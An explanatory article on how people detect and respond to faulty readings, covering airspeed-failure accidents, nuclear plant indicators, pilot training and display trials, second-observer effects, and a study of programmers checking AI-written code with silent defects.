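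Most crews detected an anomaly, but eight of them, roughly 30%, failed to understand it. This was the largest breakdown at any stage. Three crews did not know the limits of their autopilot, one relied on altitudes from air traffic control that came from the aircraft's own faulty data, one failed to recognise a stall or recover from it, and one blamed turbulence. Only two distrusted the valid airspeed display, which was the main error studied in the juice factory experiments.

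Faults in one channel and faults in several were about equally common, and crews lost control of the aircraft in both. When crews lost control in the single-channel cases, a correct airspeed reading was still on the panel. In the two events where every airspeed display failed, the crews kept control. Two events are too few to show that a total loss is easier to handle, but it might be, because a crew with no airspeed reading has no false one to follow.

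The crews received an alert in 80% of the events, though most alerts indicated the airspeed problem only indirectly. In nine events the aircraft gave overspeed and stall warnings together, and six of those flights left the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and attitudes within which the aircraft flies safely. The stall warning was correct in five of the nine events and the overspeed warning in two, while the other two lacked enough data to tell. The two warnings can conflict because the overspeed warning usually depends on the pitot-static system and the stall warning on the vanes that measure the wing's angle to the airflow.

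The analysts inferred what crews understood from the crews' actions, and counted an attempt to recover by switching on the autopilot as a lack of understanding. Part of the link between poor understanding and bad outcomes therefore comes from how the events were coded. The analysts also knew how each flight had ended, and they do not report whether a second reader would have coded the events the same way.

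### Ninety-nine crews in a hundred

A Boeing team used the service record to ask how reliable crews need to be. It estimated that unreliable airspeed occurs about once in 10 million flight hours. The certification limit for catastrophic events is about one in a billion flight hours. If every mishandled event ends in catastrophe, then

largest acceptable share of mishandled events = 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁷ = 1 in 100

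At least 99 crews in 100 must therefore respond well. Boeing's method calculates the crew reliability that the design requires, rather than estimating how often crews err. Engineers and pilots then judge whether the displays, procedures and training give crews enough support to reach it. They answer about 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an indication looks normal although it is wrong in context, and whether the crew has to pick a checklist without a message that names it.

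Crews responded appropriately during takeoff, which the team credited to the well-trained check at 80 knots. Their responses in flight cast doubt on the figure of 99 in 100. On the Birgenair flight, the 80-knot check exposed the fault, but the crew took off anyway.

Experience could hardly confirm such a figure. To show with 95% confidence that crews mishandle fewer than 1% of these events, analysts would need 299 consecutive events without a failure. At one event in 10 million flight hours, that would take about 3 billion flight hours. The requirement is also stricter than it needs to be because it assumes that every mishandled event is catastrophic, while some crews misread the situation and still land safely.

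### A correct reading within reach

The Birgenair captain had a correct display beside him and another in front of the first officer. He attributed the odd messages to the aircraft's time on the ground, which was nearly right. JIAA believes that the aircraft had stood for 20 days, with the probes uncovered for at least part of that time, and that this let the blockage form. But the captain used this explanation to dismiss the warnings in general ("We don't believe them") instead of asking which instrument a long stay on the ground would affect.

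Less than half a minute later, the overspeed warning sounded. The captain's airspeed channel gave about 353 knots while the ground speed was 199 knots. He said that it did not matter and had the circuit breaker pulled to silence the warning. He was right to disregard it, but he did not go on to reject his airspeed display, which used the same channel. The stall warning, which was real, began 13 seconds after the overspeed warning stopped, when the crew had just learned that a warning could be false.

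The relief captain, the third pilot in the cockpit, twice said "ADI", the name of the attitude indicator, which JIAA interprets as a hint to lower the nose. The first officer tried to select altitude hold, which could not work because the autopilot had already disconnected. JIAA gives the crew's failure to recognise the stall warning and recover as the probable cause and the blocked tube as only a contributing factor. In a simulator, investigators found that full thrust and the normal stall recovery would have saved the aircraft. They already knew what was wrong, so the test does not show that the recovery was easy to find.

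The corporate jet crew in 1991 also rejected a display that was working correctly. According to Etherington and colleagues, the airspeed on the first officer's display rose during a night climb until the overspeed warning sounded. The pilots reduced power, and the airspeed on the captain's display fell because the aircraft was slowing, but they took this drop to be the fault from the previous flight returning.

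In October 1996, an Aeroperu 757 took off with its static ports taped over. According to BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, the pilots came to depend on altitudes that the controller read to them, without realising that these came from their own aircraft's transponder. The cockpit and radar altitudes both relied on the covered ports, so the controller's readings repeated the error and seemed to confirm it. The radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the surface, did not depend on the ports, and the Peruvian report held that the crew should have heeded it and the ground proximity warning. The aircraft struck the sea after about 30 minutes in the air. BEA adds that many crews, not only at Aeroperu, had received none of the information that should have reached them urgently after the Birgenair accident eight months earlier.

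Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had a similar difficulty on 28 March 1979. A relief valve opened to reduce pressure after a pump failure and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. The light on the control panel showed whether the system was commanding the valve to open, not whether the valve was actually open. The light went out when the command ended, so the operators thought the valve was closed. An indicator that shows only the command cannot reveal that a valve has failed to respond to it.

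MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, a set of lecture slides, explains what followed as confirmation bias, saying that the operators believed the coolant level was too high and filtered out gauges that contradicted them. This explanation is incomplete, because the operators also had real evidence for their mistaken belief. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor itself, and the level gauge they did have, on a connected tank called the pressurizer, read high while the reactor was losing water.

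### One sensor feeding the automation

A pilot can compare two displays, but automatic equipment may act on a false reading without comparing it with another. On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter gave a height of −8 feet. The automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The aircraft slowed until it stalled and crashed short of the runway, killing nine people.

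Controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway early without telling the pilots to descend, so it had to approach the normal glide path from above (Dutch Safety Board, 2010). The pilots needed to lose height and speed, so they expected idle thrust. Nothing looked wrong for 70 seconds, according to *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), a study commissioned by the Board. After that, the sign of trouble was that the thrust did not increase again and the throttle mode did not change. The mode display read "RETARD" in both the normal descent mode and the landing mode, so the pilots could not use it to tell which mode was active. They were completing the landing checklist while the speed fell below the approach speed over about 30 seconds.

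The crew had noticed the altimeter problem earlier in the descent. They were using the right-hand autopilot and flight control computer, which had their own altimeter, and Dekker thinks they may have chosen this setup to keep the fault out of the automation. They could not have learned from their manuals or training that the automatic throttle always used the left altimeter, whichever autopilot was flying. If Dekker is right, they had identified the bad channel and wrongly believed they had isolated it, as the 757 crew leaving Accra had a month earlier.

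The investigators disagree about how much the pilots should have caught. The Board points out that the approach was not stabilised at 1,000 feet and that the airline's rules required the crew to abandon it. In its summary of the Board's report, Flight Safety Foundation writes that the crew neglected or dismissed signs that they should go around. Dekker finds no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed, and notes that the captain had almost 11,000 hours on the 737. He also objects that advising pilots to mistrust the machine and watch it more closely leaves in place a design in which one sensor can cause an accident.

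These positions are more compatible than they sound. Going around would have interrupted the sequence of events even if nobody had noticed the false height, which is a good argument for the rule. Only Dekker's account explains why three pilots in the cockpit missed the falling speed, though he acknowledges that data on what people did never fully establish why they did it.

Six weeks later, the same kind of fault occurred at Sydney, but the landing was uneventful. ATSB's *Avionics system event* (2010), an Australian investigation report, describes a 737-800 whose left radio altimeter produced spurious data on approach. The thrust levers moved towards idle, and the pilot corrected them immediately. The ground proximity system gave an alert and the autopilot disconnected at the same moment, so the crew had a sudden prompt that the Amsterdam crew lacked. They may also have known about the Amsterdam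 accident. Two flights are too few to separate these influences from differences in skill.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crews allow a closer comparison, because they met the same fault in the same aircraft on consecutive flights. In October 2018, technicians fitted a Lion Air jet with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Just after takeoff on the next flight, the captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The captain compared both displays with the standby instruments, concluded that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. A system called MCAS, which used one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, kept trimming the nose down, so the crew turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta.

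The first crew's written report to the technicians mentioned the disagreeing speeds and altitudes but left out the stall warning and the use of the switches. The next morning, 29 October, another crew flew the aircraft as Lion Air 610. They countered the nose-down trim more than 20 times but did not use the switches, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Neither crew had been told that MCAS existed, but the first had a third pilot in the cockpit, so the two flights are not fully comparable. They still show that people could manage this fault with the equipment on board, and that one crew's success did not make it likely that the next crew would succeed.

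The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines 302 should have known more than the Lion Air pilots, because Boeing had issued instructions after that accident. On 10 March 2019, their left angle-of-attack reading jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after takeoff, while the right one showed about 15. They used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, but the engines were still at high power, and at that speed the air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

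Sometimes the crew cannot act before a false signal takes effect. Qantas 72, an Airbus A330, pitched down twice without any command from its pilots off Western Australia on 7 October 2008, injuring 119 people. Australian investigators found that one of the three units that process air data and motion data was sending bursts of false values, including angle-of-attack values. The sensors themselves were working, although Etherington and colleagues attribute the event to an angle-of-attack sensor. When a value was out of line, the flight control computers ignored it and held the last good one for 1.2 seconds. Two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get past this safeguard, and the computers then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that was not happening. The captain could react only after the aircraft had begun to drop.

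### Several channels wrong together

On XL Airways Germany 888T, an A320, two frozen vanes outvoted the correct one. Workers had rinsed the aircraft a few days earlier without protecting the vanes, and the water that got in froze at altitude. The pilots deliberately slowed the aircraft and waited for its low-speed protection to act, in what BEA describes as an improvised demonstration. The protection could not act because it depended on the frozen vanes, and seven people died. Nothing on the panel showed the crew that the vanes disagreed, but they had an indirect cue, because they could work out from the aircraft's weight how slowly it could safely fly.

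The best-known case is Air France 447, an A330 crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009. Ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, and the autopilot disconnected. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, thinks the crew noticed the disconnection alarm rather than the change in the displayed speeds, which was far less conspicuous. Within about ten seconds, both pilots had said that the speed indications were missing or bad.

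By then the pilot flying had pulled the nose up, too hard for that altitude. BEA attributes the size of this first input to startle but finds no single explanation for why he kept pulling. The other pilot read out a series of messages on the central screen, which listed consequences such as the loss of automatic thrust but not the unreliable airspeed itself. Neither pilot called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, although both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months. In that exercise the fault came shortly after takeoff and set off no warnings. BEA suggests that the crew did not connect the real fault with the practised one because the symptoms differed. The 747 pilots similarly mishandled familiar emergencies that came in an unfamiliar form.

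The other pilot then switched the right-hand display to the third channel. A similar switch would have removed the false reading at Puerto Plata, where one probe was blocked. Here the second channel was about to recover, so the pilot flying saw a false speed for longer because of the switch. Switching channels can fail when ice blocks and clears all three probes at different times.

The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of those seconds. BEA calculates that the first two channels were correct again by the time the stall warning began, but the aircraft was already climbing into a stall. The crew never recovered from it, and all 228 people aboard died. Later in the descent, the stall warning stopped whenever the computers classed the extreme angle-of-attack readings as invalid and returned when one of the readings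 became valid, so the warning could stop while the aircraft was still stalled.

BEA also simulated the first minute without the pilot's inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with only small changes in pitch and height. False airspeed in steady cruise therefore gives the crew time to think, provided nobody makes a large correction first.

### The faults that nobody investigates

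All these cases come from a sample biased toward failures. Suppose crews meet 1,000 airspeed faults and mishandle 10. If investigators study all 10 but only 20 of the 990 that went well, crews will have failed in 10 of the 30 recorded events, or a third, although the true failure rate is 1 in 100. Seven of the 31 events in the 2012 classification were accidents, and the same kind of selection could have produced that proportion even if crews handled nearly all such faults well.

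Selection can also distort comparisons within the sample. The stall warning was valid in every accident in the 2012 classification, but this does not show that it is always reliable, because an aircraft that crashed after slowing down is one whose stall warning would have been right. Among the incidents, invalid stall warnings were more common than invalid overspeed warnings.

If a display goes wrong for a minute and recovers without anyone noticing, the crew has nothing to report. Incident files will therefore tend to overstate how often people detect faults, even though they understate how often people handle them well. Most of the 31 crews detected an anomaly, but this bias may have inflated that share, and an alert of some kind prompted most of the crews that did.

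A better comparison needs a count of all the crews who met the fault, whatever happened next. BEA partly provided this by studying 13 earlier airspeed losses in cruise on A330s and the closely related A340. The autopilot disconnected by itself every time, and nine aircraft gave a stall warning. The longest continuous loss of valid speed lasted three minutes and 20 seconds.

All 13 aircraft stayed within their flight envelope, and apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. Yet four of the crews (31%) did not identify the situation as unreliable airspeed. This is close to the 30% in the 2012 classification, but the two sets of events may overlap, and with only 13 crews the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 61%. The standard was also strict, because it counted crews who regarded the speeds as wrong rather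 than unreliable as having failed to identify the situation. Two of the four crews did this, and the other two thought that the angle-of-attack readings disagreed.

BEA found no sign that any of the crews had applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure or its memorised first steps. But Airbus had told Air France that the memorised steps were only for situations in which safety was compromised, and that cruise was not one of them. The pilots generally kept their existing attitude or descended a little, and this worked. In two cases, though, crews re-engaged an autopilot while two airspeed readings agreed but were both false.

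Other crews faced much the same fault as the Air France crew and kept control, but their good outcomes do not show that crews are reliable enough. With no loss of control in 13 events, the true rate could still be as high as 21%, far above the 1% in Boeing's calculation. BEA could also study only events with enough data, so it left out a 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM that had no crew report. On that flight, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the control would go. The nose reached 13 degrees, and the loads on the aircraft swung from nearly twice normal gravity to slightly below zero.

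By November 2009, Airbus had counted 32 events since 2003 in which ice had probably blocked at least two probes on these aircraft. It had learned of 12 of them only after the accident. One loss of control in about 32 events is roughly 3%. But one airline outside France searched its recorded flight data and found 14 events, of which its crews had noticed and reported four. If other airlines had missed events at the same rate, the total would have been about 110, and about 1% would have ended in loss of control. This estimate is very rough because it relies on one airline and one accident, and the true share could be several times higher or lower.

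Missing reports have little effect on Boeing's calculation because the unreported faults are mostly ones that ended well. If faults are three times as common as the records show, crews must be three times less likely to mishandle each one, but counting the missing faults also lowers the measured failure rate by about a factor of three. The number of catastrophes per flight hour stays the same. Without the missing reports, however, the records don't show how well crews usually handle faults or how often they never notice them.

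They can also hide the fault itself. The Dutch Safety Board found that crews had managed every earlier radio altimeter problem of the kind seen at Amsterdam, and that most of these problems went unreported. It thought Boeing might have seen the need for a new analysis sooner had it received more reports. In *Turkish airliner crashes at Schiphol*, a thread on a pilots' forum, the anonymous user Safety Concerns (2011) posted what appears to be a passage from the full Dutch report. According to that passage, the accident aircraft had recorded 148 false radio altimeter heights in 1,143 flights over ten months, which would be about one for every eight flights. Most would have been harmless, because a false height matters much more when the automatic throttle is controlling speed close to the ground. A fair failure rate for the Amsterdam fault would have to count only the flights on which the reading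 could have cut the engine power. Recorded data can supply that count, but they seldom show whether anyone on board had noticed.

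## Trials of training, procedures, displays and a second observer

Accident reports usually recommend remedies, but later accidents seldom show whether the remedies worked, because few crews meet the same fault again. A trial can test a remedy by giving the same fault to people with and without it. Researchers have tested procedures for surprised pilots, less predictable training, clearer displays and adding a second person. Most of their trials measure what people do once something has visibly gone wrong, so they provide more evidence about identification and response than about detection.

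### A four-step procedure for surprised pilots

In the model of startle and surprise, stress makes it hard to replace a wrong explanation, so pilots should reason better after calming down. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested a procedure based on this idea, which pilots remember by the word COOL (calm down, observe, outline, lead). After doing anything needed at once to keep control of the aircraft, the pilot calms down by taking a deep breath, sitting upright and relaxing the shoulders and hands. The pilot then reads out the pitch, speed, bank angle, altitude and vertical speed before trying to explain anything. Next, the pilot outlines what does and does not make sense and forms a diagnosis, and finally makes a plan and carries it out.

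Twelve Dutch airline pilots learned COOL and 12 others did not. Both groups had a ten-minute briefing on startle and surprise and flew five practice scenarios, so they differed mainly in the procedure. Each pilot then flew four test scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. The four problems were a flap stuck on one side, cargo sliding towards the tail on takeoff, a bird strike that set off a false stall warning, and a faulty airspeed display. The table gives the average share of the researchers' criteria that pilots met.

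| Aspect of performance | COOL group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying responses | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The better decisions were mostly cautious. More COOL pilots avoided the full flap setting after one flap had stuck, flew a higher circuit after the cargo moved, or gave themselves a longer final approach when the indicated airspeed was false. The COOL group did better on all five measures of decision-making. No single measure is convincing alone, but the combined difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

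The immediate responses were worse (p = 0.023). Ten COOL pilots let the nose rise too far when the cargo slid back. Five of the eight whose recordings survive began reading out their instruments before they had brought the nose down, although the researchers had told them to fly the aircraft first. Four COOL pilots and no control pilots also banked too steeply when the flap stuck. Starting the readout too early can't be the whole explanation, because recordings survive for two of those four and neither had done so.

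The airspeed scenario is the closest to the faults at Puerto Plata and elsewhere. From liftoff, the displayed speed fell another knot below the true speed every second, so pilots could not get the display to show their target climb speed even at full throttle. No alarm announced the fault. A card in the cockpit listed the normal nose attitudes and power settings, which pilots could use if they stopped trusting the display. Landman and colleagues counted pilots as having identified the problem if they reduced power from full throttle within two minutes. Six of the 12 pilots in each group did so.

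COOL therefore had no visible effect on identification of the false reading, though a sizeable effect could have gone undetected in groups this small. About half the pilots would be expected to identify it in time even if COOL had no effect, because the researchers had set the two-minute limit at the average identification time in an earlier trial. Two minutes was a generous limit. If attitude and power imply a speed with a standard deviation of 15 knots, as in the earlier example of an ideal observer, the error reaches three standard deviations after 45 seconds. After two minutes it is 120 knots, more than the 115 knots that pilots were supposed to fly in the circuit.

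Throttle movement is an indirect measure, since a pilot who suspects the display may sensibly keep the power on while checking it. One COOL pilot wondered early on whether an indicator had failed, put the question aside, and later slowed towards a stall to test the indicator. The aircraft kept flying at a displayed speed at which it should have stalled. *Startle & Surprise Intervention Training* (Van Middelaar, 2018), the thesis behind the trial, reports that all 24 pilots eventually identified the fault and flew by attitude and power.

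The observe step may be too general to help a pilot detect a false instrument reading, because the pilot could read a speed aloud without asking whether it fits the attitude and power. The outline step prompts that question, but only if the pilot already finds the number odd.

COOL thus improved the later, deliberate part of the response but worsened the first part. Pilots who used it reported somewhat more mental effort and anxiety than the control group, though neither difference was statistically significant. They also rated their understanding of the scenarios significantly lower. Van Middelaar suggests that having to put the problem into words made them more aware of what they did not know. One control pilot was content to land safely and let the technicians find the cause, which is reasonable if the aircraft can be flown without a diagnosis.

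The test came right after the training, and the COOL pilots knew the researchers were interested in the procedure. They may have applied it more eagerly than they would in service, which could have exaggerated both the benefit and the harm.

Some pilots found COOL too elaborate to use when startled, so Piras, Landman and colleagues tested a shorter version, Aviate-Breathe-Check, in *Easy as ABC*. The pilot stabilises the flight path, then relaxes, then checks the instruments without having to read them aloud. Thirteen airline pilots learned it and 12 did not, and both groups flew the stuck-flap and cargo scenarios.

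The shorter procedure had no significant effect on performance, stress or mental effort. Performance was measured by one decision in each scenario, whether to select full landing flap, and selecting it made the aircraft much harder to control. After the flap stuck, 6 of 11 trained pilots selected full flap, compared with 5 of 12 in the control group. After the cargo moved, the counts were 2 of 13 and 5 of 12. These numbers are too small to show that the shorter procedure lost COOL's benefit. It is also unknown whether the shorter procedure avoided making pilots' immediate responses worse, as COOL had, because Piras and colleagues did not score those responses.

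In the cargo scenario, pilots gave Aviate-Breathe-Check an average usefulness rating of 7.0 out of 10, against 5.2 for COOL in the earlier trial. The ratings did not differ significantly in the flap scenario. The COOL pilots had used a five-point scale, so the comparison depends on how one converts their scores. Neither scenario involved a false instrument, so this trial does not show whether Aviate-Breathe-Check helps with one.

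### Practising failures in an unpredictable order

Another approach is to change how pilots practise. In 2018, researchers at Delft gave 20 airline pilots 14 short runs with engine and rudder failures in a simulator of the same light aircraft. Half the pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated the same few runs in long blocks. The other half got the failures in mixed order, with changes in timing, wind and the side of the aircraft affected. On the first run of each pair, this group knew only that something would fail.

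The main test combined a partial engine failure with a rudder that lost most of its effect, at a different airport. Nine of the 10 pilots with varied practice landed on the runway. Only two of the 10 with predictable practice did, and four in that group lost control. The effect is large for about half an hour of flying, and varied practice took no more simulator time. During practice, however, the pilots in the varied group generally took longer to name the failure, so an instructor who judged the training by how smoothly each session went might prefer predictable practice, even though it was less useful.

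Before that test, every pilot also faced the airspeed display whose reading fell by one knot per second. Pilots with varied practice called out the fault after 118 seconds on average and the others after 136 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. With nine usable times in each group, varied practice could plausibly have made pilots anywhere from 15 seconds slower to 50 seconds faster. One pilot in the varied group never identified the fault and made an emergency landing.

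The researchers had expected no difference between the groups on the airspeed fault, since the practice contained no false instruments, and used it to check that the groups were otherwise similar. Varied practice improved pilots' responses to failures related to those they had practised, but did not clearly help them identify an unrelated one. To train crews to recognise false airspeed, an airline would probably have to vary that fault too, in cruise as well as after takeoff and with different combinations of warnings. The Air France 447 pilots had practised it only in a form quite unlike the one they later met.

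The test followed the practice almost immediately, so it is unknown how much of the advantage would last until a real failure years later. Van Middelaar suggests combining varied practice with a procedure like COOL. The combination is plausible because varied practice exercises recognition and COOL structures the decisions afterwards, but the Delft trials tested the two separately.

### A diagram of where the data come from

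A crew can identify a bad channel and still get into trouble because they do not know what else uses it. This happened at Accra and, if Dekker is right, at Amsterdam. NASA developed a cockpit diagram called the system interactive synoptic to address this problem. Its lines run from the air data and motion sensors to the pilots' displays and the automatic systems. Green lines carry valid data, white lines carry usable data of lower quality, and amber lines carry invalid data. The diagram traces each reading to its source and to whatever depends on it, whereas an ecological interface shows how readings should relate to one another.

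Etherington and colleagues tested the diagram and similar displays in three experiments with a total of 68 airline pilots, who worked in pairs. In the second experiment, ice blocked all the pitot probes and static ports as the aircraft descended through 9,000 feet. The message "UNRELIABLE AIRSPEED" appeared, the automatic flying systems stopped working, and the pilots' displays switched to a backup airspeed calculated from the wing's angle to the airflow. Crews with the standard checklist took an average of 12 minutes 25 seconds to finish it, while crews with the diagram and a shortened checklist took 9 minutes 21 seconds, about a quarter less.

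These crews did not have to detect the problem or identify a bad channel, because the message named the fault and the aircraft chose the replacement source. The gain was in understanding the consequences and working through the response. The effect of the diagram also cannot be separated from that of the shorter checklist, because the designers had cut the airspeed checklist from six pages to three by moving its notes onto the diagram. Some crews might have saved time with a shorter text alone.

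Crews in the third experiment needed only 6 minutes 18 seconds, but they had more training and a simpler fault, with the static ports clear. Etherington and colleagues give no time for crews without the diagram in that experiment, so this time does not show a further improvement. Even six minutes is long for some emergencies. At Puerto Plata, about two and a half minutes passed between the captain's question about the two displays and the crash. A crew in that position needs safe attitude and power settings immediately, and later versions of the diagram displayed these for the aircraft's current weight and configuration.

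In *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues had 12 airline crews fly a Boeing 737 simulator in which only the left pitot tube became blocked during the climb. The airspeed on the left display rose until a false overspeed warning sounded continuously. The automatic throttle reduced power and the true speed fell, which the right display showed correctly. The "IAS DISAGREE" caution came on after about ten seconds, but the only instruction in its checklist was to use another checklist, which the crew had to find.

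The six crews with the diagram completed the airspeed checklist in a median of 2.5 minutes, compared with 6.6 minutes for the six without it. Some of this gain may come from practice. Every crew handled its first failure with ordinary displays and its second with the diagram, so the crews with the diagram had just dealt with a hydraulic failure, while the airspeed fault was the other crews' first failure.

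Five of the six crews with the diagram declared an emergency, compared with two of the six without it. Etherington and colleagues call this difference significant, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The other crew with the diagram descended in response to the false overspeed warning before looking at the diagram or the checklist, and the descent took the aircraft past its real speed limit.

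In this trial the diagram identified the fault for the crew by marking the left airspeed as unreliable. The marking was correct because the researchers had chosen the fault. A computer on a real aircraft would have to work out which source was wrong, which is difficult when bad sensors still send data that look valid. Etherington and colleagues describe a simulator session in which the pitot probes of two recently certified aircraft failed one after another. Neither aircraft indicated the first failure to the pilots. After the last failure, one aircraft switched the left display to a calculated airspeed and alerted both pilots. The other displayed a caution that the standby airspeed had failed, although it was the only correct airspeed left, and its automation continued to follow the false data. A diagram based on that aircraft's fault detection would presumably have shown the false sources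 in green and the correct one in amber.

Crews also need training to use the diagram. In the second of the three NASA experiments, crews learned about it only in a classroom, and they rated its usability lower than crews in the other two. Some said they had not had enough practice. Certification may be the larger obstacle. Pilots can treat existing system diagrams as optional, but once a checklist depends on a diagram for its notes, the diagram becomes essential equipment and the manufacturer has to certify it as such.

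### Flying with one pilot or two

NASA has tested how much difference a second pilot makes. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Collins and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in a Boeing 737-800 simulator that varied the size of the crew. According to Flight Safety Foundation, 36 pilots in 18 crews flew between Denver and Albuquerque in a cockpit with no new technology. False airspeed was one of six kinds of failure they faced.

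*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Dual Generator Failure*, by Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, describes three crew arrangements. Some pilots faced a failure as a normal crew of two, some faced it alone, and others flew as a reduced crew, in which the second pilot was away when the failure occurred and then came back. Different people flew each arrangement, so nobody had already practised the same failure with a different number of pilots.

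Flight Safety Foundation's *Cutting Back?* quotes NASA's overall conclusion that human adaptability was instrumental in safe recoveries, even with a single pilot. However, in the later paper on the 737 diagram, Etherington and colleagues cite the airspeed-fault part of the experiment as evidence that airline pilots still have "significant confusion" about airspeed failures.

Both conclusions can be true, because a pilot can hold a safe attitude and land without ever being sure which display was wrong. But a safe recovery measures response, and does not establish how much a second pilot adds to detection or identification. If the crews were split evenly, each arrangement had about six, so only a very large difference would have been detectable.

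When a reduced crew is trying to identify a faulty channel, a pilot returning to the cockpit may question a wrong explanation that a colleague has already accepted. But the returning pilot has missed the start of the fault, when a sudden jump on one display might have shown which channel had failed. If the colleague begins by describing the situation, the returning pilot may accept the same wrong explanation before looking at the instruments.

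### Two people making the same check

Adding a second observer seems to offer the same benefit as adding a second channel. If each of two people misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

or 4% of faults. The multiplication is valid only if one person's miss leaves the other's chance of missing unchanged. Suppose instead that one fault in ten is invisible to everyone, perhaps because both people look at a display fed by the same bad sensor, and that each person independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but together they miss about 11%.

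The second observer can also help less than expected because both people make less effort. If each starts to miss 35% because the other is there, together they miss about 12%, even if their misses are independent. The table compares these cases with a single observer who misses 20%.

| Two observers | Each misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 20% | 4% |
| One fault in ten invisible to both | 20% | 11% |
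| Independent misses, less effort | 35% | 12% |
| Both always miss the same faults | 20% | 20% |

Reduced effort alone would cancel the whole benefit of a second observer only if each person's miss rate rose from 20% to about 45%, since 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how much people's effort changes when they work with a partner. Thirty-six participants, nearly all of them students, did three jobs in a simulated chemical plant control room. In one, an automatic system diagnosed the state of a reaction chamber and proposed an action. Participants could verify each diagnosis by opening two readings. Some worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result counted. A partition separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk.

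People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85 each, a significant difference. Psychologists call this social loafing, meaning that people put less effort into a task they share. Between them, the two partners checked an average of 125 different diagnoses, 13 more than one person alone. This difference was not significant, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 fewer to 31 more.

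Two people who each checked as often as the solo participants, and skipped diagnoses independently, would have covered about 137 of the 144. The pairs covered fewer because each member checked less. At their rate of 85 checks each, independent skipping would give about 120. The pairs covered slightly more than that, so there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same diagnoses. The second person doubled the labour but added only about half the coverage that would have been gained if both had checked as often as the solo participants.

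The pairs' advantage was also greatest at the start. They did better than people working alone in the first two of 12 four-minute blocks, but then those working alone began to check more and those with partners slightly less. If that trend continued over a working shift, a second person might add very little, though 48 minutes of data is too little to establish this.

The automation never made a mistake in this experiment, so Cymek and colleagues could measure how much people checked it but not whether they would detect a failure. They describe earlier experiments that partly link the two. In two of these, people who believed they had a partner checked less and were more likely to miss the automation's failures. In another, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that pairs made no fewer errors than individuals when monitoring with an automatic aid.

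Unlike these participants, airline pilots talk to each other and each have assigned duties, so they can question a reading together and divide the checks. But talking can also make their judgements less independent. The Birgenair first officer agreed with his captain about the alternate source although his own display was right.

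## Experiments with people checking the work of AI systems

A person checking an AI system's work may have several pieces of evidence about it, as a pilot has several airspeed displays. A programmer using a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits code on request, can look at the task description, the code and the results of automatic checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when the code is wrong but the checks pass.

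### A coding agent with hidden mistakes

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short programming tasks, such as totalling members' bills or merging overlapping class times. An AI agent wrote the requested function straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and run automatic checks. The code had to pass these checks before they could hand it in, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

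The researchers decided in advance whether the agent's first version would be correct. It was correct in two of the six tasks. In two it had a visible defect, so the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. In the other two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but did not make the checks fail. Each of the two rounds had one task of each kind, and participants saw how their first three solutions had done before starting the second.

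In the billing task, the silently defective code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. The task brief, the code and the checks all gave evidence about whether the function met the brief, so they were partly redundant. But the checks tested only a few inputs, none of which exposed the refund error. A participant could find the error by comparing the code with the brief, or by entering a charge and an equal refund for the same member, which should have left a balance of zero.

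Correct code and silently wrong code were both certain to pass, so for an ideal observer a pass had a likelihood ratio of 1 between them. It ruled out only a visible defect. Correct and silently wrong code appeared equally often, so half of the versions that passed at the first attempt were wrong. Participants could not have known that proportion at the start, but they did know that a pass did not prove the code was correct.

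Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher on the tasks they got right.

Time on the task was a better guide to whether participants resolved a silent defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on repairing the defect, so the difference does not show that five more minutes of checking would have led them to resolve the defects they missed. Participants who resolved a defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably predict whether participants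 would catch a defect.

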